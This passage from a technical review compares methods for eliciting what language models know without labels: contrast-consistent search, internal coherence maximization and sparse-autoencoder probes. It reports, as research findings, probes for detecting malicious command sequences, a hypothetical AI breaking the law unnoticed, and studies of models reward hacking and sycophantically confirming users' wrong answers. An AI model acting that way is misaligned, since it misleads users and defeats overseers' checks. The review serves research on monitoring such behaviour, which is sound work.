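Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy the most because it is the most salient feature to Llama 3.1 8B, the model they used. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the same drop in accuracy that salience is meant to explain. Measuring the variance along each feature's direction would be an independent test. Unlike punctuation, a professor's answer in ordinary text is evidence about what is true, so a model that gives it weight isn't simply confusing truth with something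 else.

They also used two datasets in which the competing features occurred naturally. One of these, LIAR, consists of political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt was about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the prompt was about accuracy, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

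Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, some of them toxic and some sexually explicit. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt, and repeats the process. Naming the target in the prompt therefore often failed to make it the most salient feature. Training on labels for an easier task failed too, since the resulting probe also followed leaning and toxicity.

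### Skewed training data

CCS needs training data in which true and false claims are both common. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that a method whose performance depends on such balance isn't truly unsupervised. The dependence comes from normalisation. If every claim in the training data is false, every "Yes" activation in the earlier example is (5, −1) and every "No" activation is (−5, 1). Subtracting each group's mean turns every activation into (0, 0), which removes the information about truth along with the information about the final word. The same happens if every claim is true.

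Only half of this prediction held when Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions among the mathematics problems. Training on only correct solutions made CCS and PCA significantly worse, but training on only incorrect solutions left them as good as with balanced data, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that some incorrect solutions are more obviously wrong than others. If two of them have truth values of −0.5 and −1.5 instead of −1 each, subtracting the mean leaves 0.5 and −0.5, so they still differ along the truth direction. Correct solutions may vary less in their truth values.

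Security data is normally skewed because most monitored activity is harmless. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy piece of malware. The label-free methods did poorly even when half of the sequences were malicious. In a blog post on the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that sorts by length can't tell them apart.

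The probe trained on labelled number comparisons did best on Llama 3.1 70B when 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, with an AUROC of 0.87 against at most 0.75 for the other methods. It had an advantage because it never used the skewed data. On the 8B model, it fell short of the 0.75 that CCS achieved with balanced data. In this detection test, the probe ranked command sequences that another model had already written, so the results are not evidence that the same direction could stop a model from writing them.

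### Questions without an answer

CCS assumes that each question has a correct answer. Its confidence loss pushes the probe towards 0 or 1 even when the question is a matter of values or beyond the model's knowledge. To test for overconfidence, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political claims.

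They measured this with the share of the variance in scores that comes from the mathematics solutions:

½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where *G* is the set of scores for mathematics, *P* is the set of scores for politics, and each μ is a mean. Suppose half the mathematics scores are 1 and half are −1, so that their variance is 1. If every political claim scores 0, the measure is 1. If the political claims are also split between 1 and −1, it is 0.5. If they all score 3, the measure is about 0.18, because most of the variance then comes from the difference between the two topics.

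None of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached 0.6 on this measure, although some methods ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8 on Llama 3.1 70B. CCS learned to separate mathematics from politics, which was an easy way to produce confident outputs. Bootstrapped prompting treated the political claims as factual and classified all the liberal ones as correct. A supervised probe did well because its training data gave political claims a target of 0.5. Labels can thus mark a question as having no answer, which the CCS loss can't do because it penalises outputs near 0.5.

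### Ensembles and hybrids

If truth is one of several salient features, a method could collect many candidate directions and choose among them later. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles of 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or principal components. In the label-free version, they flipped the sign of each new direction before adding it if it disagreed with the existing members on most examples. This works if the majority tracks truth, but the majority could track political leaning instead.

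A hybrid version found the directions from unlabelled data, then weighted them by their performance on the labelled number comparisons. Each weight was proportional to *e* raised to the power (AUROC − 0.5)/0.1, so a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 55 times as much as one that did no better than guessing. Another hybrid trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions and a supervised loss for the easy ones.

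These methods sometimes helped, but none was reliable. The PCA ensembles that avoided political leaning on LIAR still picked up toxicity on Civil Comments. Canavan and colleagues found that cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the problems with a professor's opinion. This may be because the professor's agreement with one solution does not divide the activations into groups as clearly as "Banana" and "Shed" do.

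### When salience can replace labels

Salience can replace labels if the target accounts for most of the variation left after normalisation. Contrast pairs are one way to arrange this, because the two halves differ in little except the answer. On simple statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes reached 99 to 100% accuracy at the answer token. The training data usually needs a fair number of both answers, and the target has to be salient to the model. For example, internal coherence maximization did no better than guessing when the target was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

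A user without labels has little way to tell whether these conditions hold. Low loss is no evidence, since a probe for any consistent feature can achieve it. Agreement between methods is weak evidence. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, and both followed Alice's opinion. Stable results can also mislead. Different runs of CCS found different features when the distraction was random words, which would have alerted a careful user, but when it was Alice's stated opinion, the runs settled on the wrong feature. Schouten and Bloem's ranking of directions can reveal two competing features, but a user would still mistake a single dominant distraction for the intended feature.

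Stricter consistency tests could rule out some distractions. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) checked whether a CCS probe that accepts a harmless statement also rejects its harmful opposite. They applied the test to 16 models and also replaced "not" with a meaningless string to see whether the probes depended on the negation. Someone must mark which statement in each pair is harmful, so the test isn't label-free. It also can't rule out that the probe has found the opinions of a person whose views are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such people, because knowing what different groups believe helps to predict what they write.

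A few labels would expose the worst failures. A probe whose answers are unrelated to the target gets at least 16 of 20 balanced questions right about 0.6% of the time, while a probe with 90% accuracy does so about 96% of the time. But label-free methods are most useful where nobody can supply those labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice. In that case, a user could test the probe only on easier questions, and a probe that passed could still track a distraction that occurs only in the hard ones.

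## Label quality: when the supervised baseline learns from wrong labels

Supervised methods can lose just because their labels are wrong. The main evidence that a label-free method can do better in that case comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. In its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), a model labels a dataset itself, and researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt. ICM doesn't edit activations, so its results are relevant to where labels should come from and much less to which directions to use. But the effect of wrong labels is easiest to calculate for simple classifiers fit to activations.

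### What random errors cost

Suppose annotators flip each label with probability η, whatever the example, and η is below one half. This is symmetric label noise. If the two classes are equally common, the examples marked positive are a mixture with mean (1 − η)μ₊ + ημ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the real positives and negatives. The examples marked negative have mean ημ₊ + (1 − η)μ₋. The difference in means is therefore

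(1 − 2η)(μ₊ − μ₋),

which has the same direction as before and is only shorter. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves that classifiers built from means in this way give the same answers with and without symmetric noise.

That holds for unlimited data. With a limited number of labels, noise makes good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart. A classifier whose true error rate is *e* disagrees with a noisy label if the label is right and the classifier wrong, or the other way round. The probability of this is

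(1 − η)*e* + η(1 − *e*) = η + (1 − 2η)*e*.

A better classifier still disagrees with fewer labels on average (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*), but wrong labels narrow the gap. If a fraction η = 0.3 of the labels is wrong, classifiers with true error rates of 10% and 20% disagree with 34% and 38% of the labels, so the gap falls from 10 points to 4. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as wide takes about 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. In general, *n* noisy labels are about as useful for detecting a gap as *n*(1 − 2η)² correct ones. A thousand labels are equivalent to about 640 correct ones if 10% are wrong, 360 if 20% are and 40 if 40% are.

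Diochnos gives a guarantee of the same form. Someone choosing among *H* classifiers, one of them perfect, can pick the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Its true error rate will be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is at least

2 ln(2*H*/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²].

For a thousand classifiers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,100 labels when noise is negligible and 13,200 when η = 0.3.

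A linear probe with thousands of inputs can fit a few hundred labels perfectly, including the wrong ones. This is one reason to expect sparse probes, which use only a few SAE latents, to cope better with noise. As labels get noisier, a model can also start to rely on other features. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes training reward models, which score a language model's answers, on human preferences with some of the labels swapped. When half were swapped, the labels no longer carried any information, but the scores still correlated with answer length.

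### Errors with a pattern

Suppose annotators mislabel 200 of 1,000 statements, all of them popular misconceptions. A probe that detects what people believe fits every label, while a probe that detects truth fails to match 200. Training therefore favors the belief probe, and more labels of the same kind strengthen this effect. If the 200 errors had been random, training would have favored the truth probe, which would have mismatched 20% of the labels, compared with about 32% for a belief probe that was wrong about a fifth of the statements.

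*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compares training on a weak model's errors with training on random ones. The researchers took activations from a model in the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained weak probes that could use only the first few numbers of each activation. The weak probes labelled 13,000 new examples, and a full probe trained on those labels was hardly more accurate than the weak probes. It also agreed with the weak labels considerably more often than those labels were correct, so it had copied many of the errors. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the weak labels' overall accuracy, the full probe was substantially more accurate than its training labels.

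Patterned errors are not always this harmful. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports on networks trained to read handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. Skewing the wrong labels towards particular digits made little difference as long as the correct digit remained the most common label by at least a small margin. With two classes, this requires labels to be right more often than wrong for every kind of example the model can recognise. Shared misconceptions fail this condition because most annotators give the same wrong answer.

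The distinction also appears in reinforcement learning, where automatic checkers replace annotators. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger may halt its progress or ruin it.

### How internal coherence maximization works

ICM starts with a pretrained model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and looks for a set of True and False labels *D* with a high score:

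*U*(*D*) = α·*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P* is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each claim, ICM puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt and finds the probability that the model gives to this claim's label. *P* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. *I* is the number of logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one arithmetic problem as True. The constant α, usually 50, sets the balance between *P* and *I*.

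*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can claims 3 and 4. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how the score compares two consistent labellings with one that contradicts itself:

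| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | α·*P* | *I* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first labelling beats the second because one concept, harmlessness, explains all of its labels. Reversing every label in the first would also give a consistent set, but the model assigns that set a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" means. The wording of the claims therefore determines which of the two opposite labellings is chosen, whereas CCS leaves that choice undetermined.

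The third labelling scores highest here even though it contains two contradictions, each counted in both orders. In practice, too, maximising *U* alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly. Whenever a new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries every consistent combination of labels for the pair and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, a method that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. It labels about eight claims at random, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and fixes any contradictions. If *U* rises, ICM keeps the change. If *U* falls, ICM keeps the change with probability *e*^(Δ/*T*), where Δ is the (negative) change in *U* and the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls as the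 search goes on. For a change that lowers *U* by 5, this probability is 61% at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth. ICM can also revisit claims it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the method, that all the labelled examples have to fit in one prompt, which rules out long texts. For larger datasets, they used fine-tuning instead of a prompt. They split the data into parts, trained the model on all but one, and had it relabel the one left out.

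### Results against correct labels and human labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024. The tasks were to check solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives test accuracy with each source of training labels. For the gender task, the models learned from labeled examples in a prompt. For the other tasks, they were fine-tuned on 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

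| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% |

Where correct labels were available, ICM scored within about a point of them but never beat them. It beat human labels, but these were poor. Each Alpaca training example was labelled by one annotator, while the test labels were majority votes of four. On author gender, five hired annotators were right about 60% of the time, against 80% for ICM. On the 48 pairs they labelled for training, they were right 53.8% of the time. If their errors were random, those 48 labels would be equivalent to about 0.3 correct ones (48 × (2 × 0.538 − 1)²).

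ICM also did much better than CCS, which reached 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca even with the best layer and sign. However, ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaked information from the correct labels, because it required answers to get the same label exactly when their correct labels were the same. Removing the rule made ICM only moderately worse.

Wen and colleagues then tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2025. They trained one reward model on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs of responses and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A reward model based on the larger Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants similar scores on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers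 suspect the human labels were more accurate.

The Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on only 512 human labels by 6% on average, but lost to one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two of the hardest test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Human labels had taught it something that ICM could not elicit from the pretrained model.

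Later studies of values and opinions also found that ICM roughly matches human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four open models on everyday moral judgements. For three of them, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had models predict how particular countries and political groups answer survey questions. With ICM's labels as examples in the prompt, accuracy was 71.7% for countries and 81.9% for political groups, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the examples used the groups' actual majority answers. Both studies also measure correctness against human judgements, so neither shows a label-free method correcting human mistakes.

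### Which parts of the method matter

To test whether ICM's labels work only because models tolerate wrong labels, Wen and colleagues prompted models with labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. The models did substantially worse than with ICM's labels. Mahbub and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found a loss of about eight points on both sets of survey questions.

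This looks like the reverse of the probe experiment, where random errors did less harm. The number of labels probably explains much of the difference. The full probe could average out errors over 13,000 labels, while an Alpaca prompt holds only about 160 examples. With so few, random errors obscure what the task is. ICM's errors come from the model's own understanding of the task, so the examples still point to one concept.

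In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of ICM was necessary by building simpler unsupervised methods from parts of it. They measured how far each method closed the gap between a model without examples and one with correct labels. For instance, if those two models score 50% and 70%, a method that scores 66% closes 80% of the gap.

Examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap when used in prompts, and 62 to 96% when the researchers fine-tuned on labels produced this way. Even wrong answers show a model the format and subject of a task. On Alpaca, using a single example with a random label came within a point of using correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached 68% with correct ones.

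The most useful parts of ICM were its consistency rules and its bootstrapping from the model's own predictions. Together they closed 83 to 100% of the gap with prompting and 91 to 99% with fine-tuning, without explicitly searching for mutually predictable labels. The combination is also much faster. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

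The near-tie with correct labels depended on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained around 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55%. They did not test ICM itself at this size. A plausible reason for the gap is that a model trained on a few examples mainly uses abilities it already has, while a model trained on many learns something new.

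They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. A user without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

### When the model's own labels are wrong

ICM can find a concept only if the model already connects it with the task, which is why it did no better than guessing on the preference for poems about the sun. Wen and colleagues designed this test to make ICM fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they counted that one as better. They told Llama 70B, the model under test, only to judge which poem was better. A classifier that looked for the word "sun" would have scored 100%. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Methods like ICM get their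 supervision from pretraining, so the accuracy they can guarantee depends on how closely the pretrained model approximates the source of the correct answers.

The approximation also works better for some real groups of people than others. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM's examples greatly improved predictions of survey answers from Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. With OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the examples worsened results on three of four benchmarks.

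A model's wrong labels can have a pattern, just as an annotator's can. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used seven methods other than ICM to train models with deliberately instilled faults to agree with themselves. The training usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but it more often increased sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem). Sycophantic answers can be perfectly consistent, so preferring consistency does not remove them. The distracting features that Canavan and colleagues added to their datasets misled bootstrapping in much the same way.

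A few human labels can help if the questions are chosen well. Mahbub and colleagues collected human labels for the questions whose ICM labels were hardest to predict from ICM's other labels, and this worked substantially better than labelling the same number of arbitrary questions. But a misconception that the model learned from its training data may fit well with its other answers, in which case this method would miss it.

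## Sparsity in place of labels: SAE latents against linear probes

A linear probe on one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from 2024, has about 3,500 weights. With only 100 labelled examples, infinitely many settings of these weights classify every example correctly, and the labels don't show which settings will work on new examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might narrow the choice. If one latent or a handful of them represent the concept, a researcher needs only enough labels to find them, because the SAE has already learned them from unlabelled text.

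### The argument for sparse probes

In k-sparse probing, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and the SAE and compares each latent's mean activity on positive and negative examples. The *k* latents with the largest absolute differences become the inputs of a linear probe, which ignores all the others. Three premises support the claim that such a probe needs fewer labels:

1. The model represents each input with only a few active features.
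2. The SAE recovers these features as latents.
3. The target is one of these features, or a simple combination of a few.

If all three hold, the *k* latents contain the target and little else that the probe could mistake for it.

The first premise matters because a sparse method may be able to read features that a linear probe can't. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares how many dimensions an activation needs for each approach. Suppose *s* of *N* concepts are active at once. Leaving out constants, a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity needs about *s* ln(*N*/*s*) dimensions, while a linear one needs about (*s*²/ln *s*) ln(*N*/*s*). For a million concepts with 100 active, the sparse method needs about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough only for the sparse method.

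Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the evidence that they are sparse is indirect. SAEs can rebuild most of an activation from a few latents, but this is weak evidence that the model itself uses only a few features, because random directions can do much of this too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the decoder's directions fixed at random values. With about 160 latents active per token, one such SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for an ordinary SAE of the same type.

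Results on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, are evidence against the second premise. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into 100-dimensional activations, with about 20 features active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The test was severe because sparse recovery requires on the order of 20 ln(3,200/20) dimensions, or about 101 before allowing for constants, and the activations had only 100.

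*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. Detection was scored with F1, which is 1 when a detector catches every case and raises no false alarms. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88 and linear probes 0.974. The probes had abundant labels, and the SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so some loss was inevitable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that size because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

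The third premise holds for some targets but not others. The main study of sparse probes, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found one latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.999 and another that distinguished basketball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.943. For questions about people's beliefs, the best single latent reached only 0.638. On almost all datasets, the AUROC kept rising as the probe received more latents, so most targets were spread over many latents.

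### The cost of selection

Choosing a latent also takes labels, because the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a useless one looks good by chance. Suppose a researcher measures the accuracy of each of *m* latents, at a fixed threshold, on *n* independent labelled examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one latent's measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the *m* latents is at most *m* times as large, which is known as the union bound. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives

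ε = √(ln(2*m*/δ) / 2*n*).

For 16,384 latents and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.26 with 100 labels and 0.08 with 1,000. With 100 labels, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within 26 percentage points of the true one. For a single latent chosen in advance, the margin would be 14 points. Searching the whole dictionary takes about 3.6 times as many labels as testing one latent to the same precision. Larger dictionaries widen the margin only slightly, because ε depends on the logarithm of *m*. With a million latents, it would rise from 26 points to 30.

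The bound describes the worst case, and the error on the chosen latent is usually smaller. If all 16,384 latents classified examples independently at random, the best would score about 70% on 100 balanced examples and 56% on 1,000. With 100 labels, a latent with a true accuracy of 95% would stand out, but one with 65% would not. Selection therefore needs few labels when the dictionary contains a very good latent for the target.

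The bound also doesn't show that ordinary probes are better. A comparable worst-case bound for a probe with 3,500 weights is useless at 100 labels, since the probe can fit any labelling of the examples, yet such probes often work well. The formula doesn't apply directly to the usual selection rule, because a difference in mean activity has no fixed range.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that this rule has a weakness too. Latents have different scales, so a latent that averages 20 on positive examples and 15 on negative ones, with a wide overlap, ranks above one that is always 1 on positives and 0 on negatives. They report that rescaling the latents improves probes that use fewer than 32 of them but makes little difference to larger probes.

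A dictionary can also contain a useful latent by luck. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well single latents classified texts by topics such as profession, sentiment and programming language. At one sparsity level, an SAE with random decoder directions matched the fully trained SAE at 70% accuracy. The latents were useful on new examples too, so this isn't the sampling error that Hoeffding's inequality describes. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any broad concept, so a good score for the best one doesn't show that the SAE has recovered the concept.

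### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These included identifying a historical figure's sex or occupation, detecting spam, and judging whether one sentence implied another or whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and stored the last token's activation at layer 20. Each task had up to 1,024 training examples and at least 100 test examples.

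The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. In preliminary tests, dictionary size hardly mattered, but SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used the least sparse SAE at each of three sizes, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They trained probes on 16 latents for easier interpretation and on 128 for higher accuracy. Because they based these choices partly on test results, the SAEs had a slight advantage.

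Five methods worked on the raw activations instead:

- logistic regression, the ordinary linear probe
- logistic regression on the leading principal components
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each method had ten settings to choose from. In most cases, plain logistic regression did best.

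Kantamneni and colleagues measured the benefit of SAE probes with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". A practitioner has several methods (the arrows) and picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. The researchers score the chosen method on separate test data, first with only the five baselines available and then with SAE probes added. The benefit is the difference between the two scores.

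This can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.87. If the SAE probe is added, the practitioner chooses it for its higher validation score and loses 0.02 on the test. The quiver test thus counts a method's wins only when validation scores would have led the practitioner to choose that method.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This is unsurprising because an SAE discards part of the activation and 1,024 labels are often enough to fit a good linear probe. AxBench also found that linear probes did better than SAE latents, even when it used labels to choose the latents.

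### Four harder conditions

Sparsity should help most when labels are few or unreliable, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tested four conditions that make ordinary probes harder to train. Wrong labels and a change in the kind of text both make validation scores misleading, so in those two conditions the team dropped the quiver test and compared logistic regression with one SAE probe.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
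|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver test | No gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95% of examples positive | Quiver test | No gain |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped at random | Logistic regression against 128 latents | No gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Often worse |

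The way the quiver test broke ties could have hurt SAE probes when data were scarce. With a handful of examples, many methods get a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the SAE probe. A practitioner following this rule would often have picked an SAE probe without evidence that it was better. Including several SAE probes also gave them more chances to win on validation by luck. But SAE probes also did worse when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline. They repeated the first three conditions on Llama-3.1-8B and got the same result.

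When only positive examples are scarce, adding more negative examples can help. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes with 1,024 latents, to detect spam from 1 to 10 positive examples. Using 1,750 negative examples, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045. On a test of honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, using 340 negatives gave a similar gain of 0.055. Negative examples take almost no effort to collect when the target is rare, so this is easier than training an SAE.

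Under covariate shift, the "living room" latent's AUROC fell from above 0.99 on English texts to 0.64 on French ones, because it responded to the English phrase but not to the French one. Removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant improved the SAE probes on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The main problem was that the relevant latents were too narrow.

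The most promising result for SAEs came from real label errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. On such disputed sentences, a single latent that responds to ungrammatical text matched the majority vote more often than a 128-latent probe, which matched it more often than logistic regression.

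This is weaker evidence than it looks. CoLA's own labels score 0% by definition on the sentences where they are wrong, and a coin toss would score 50%, so any classifier that fits the labels loosely has an advantage on those sentences. The latent, both probes and the original labels agreed with the vote about equally often over all the test sentences, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences with correct labels.

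### The early positive result

An earlier blog post by the study's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, reached a more favourable conclusion. It reported tests on more than 60 datasets in which SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time across training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets, and on more than 60% at higher noise levels.

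A note now at the top of the post withdraws that conclusion. In the larger study, SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines, and logistic regression could get the same results in the case studies that had seemed most promising, those on flawed datasets.

The win rates were also less favourable than they seemed. Subhash and Josh had noted that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when data were scarce. A method that wins 35% of the time is useful only if the practitioner can tell in advance when it will win. The post's results couldn't show this, because both the SAE and the best baseline were chosen by their test scores, which a practitioner wouldn't have. The change for label noise is harder to explain, since the later study used more datasets and a different SAE.

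### Reading more than the last token

The main experiments used only the last token, although evidence of a concept may appear anywhere in a text. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, SAE probes had a small advantage on one dataset when they used each latent's highest activation over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. The share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token.

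The Anthropic experiment had given its baseline the same treatment, taking the maximum of each number in the activation separately. That works poorly, because a single number in the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, an attention probe, which learns two directions, *q* and *v*. Its score for a text is

Σ *a*ₜ (*hₜ·v*), where *a*ₜ = *e*^(*hₜ·q*) / Σ *e*^(*hₛ·q*).

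Here *hₜ* is the activation at token *t*, and both sums run over all the tokens. The direction *v* detects the concept, and *q* determines how much each token counts. When the baselines also included this probe, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

Other researchers have reported that SAE probes win. In one case, the SAE probe pooled over tokens, used every latent and converted each latent's activity to on or off, while the baseline read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on/off conversion and found that it made their probes worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions against explaining the disagreement by pooling alone, since the studies also differ in their classifiers, choice of latents and baselines.

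### One layer for every task

Kantamneni and colleagues probed layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there on average. This may put sparse probes at a disadvantage. A concept could have its own latent at layer 12 but be spread over hundreds of latents at layer 20, where an ordinary probe could still combine the weak signals but a sparse probe could use only 16 latents. A fairer comparison would include each method at several layers. This objection is sound in principle, but it isn't clear how much the change would affect the result.

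In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran the same 113 tasks at every layer of newer models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. For comparison, they applied the same selection procedure to the block's own neurons, the individual numbers it computes internally, which require no dictionary training. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate candidates.

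On average, the neurons scored higher than the transcoder latents for all nine combinations of model and dictionary. With one neuron per task, the mean AUROC ranged from 0.837 to 0.883, against 0.785 to 0.849 with one latent. The neurons also scored higher with 16 of each. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best layer for each task by its test score, which inflates both sets of numbers. Their results show that a probe can be sparse without a learned dictionary, but not whether the fixed layer had held sparse probes back, because the comparison didn't include an ordinary linear probe.

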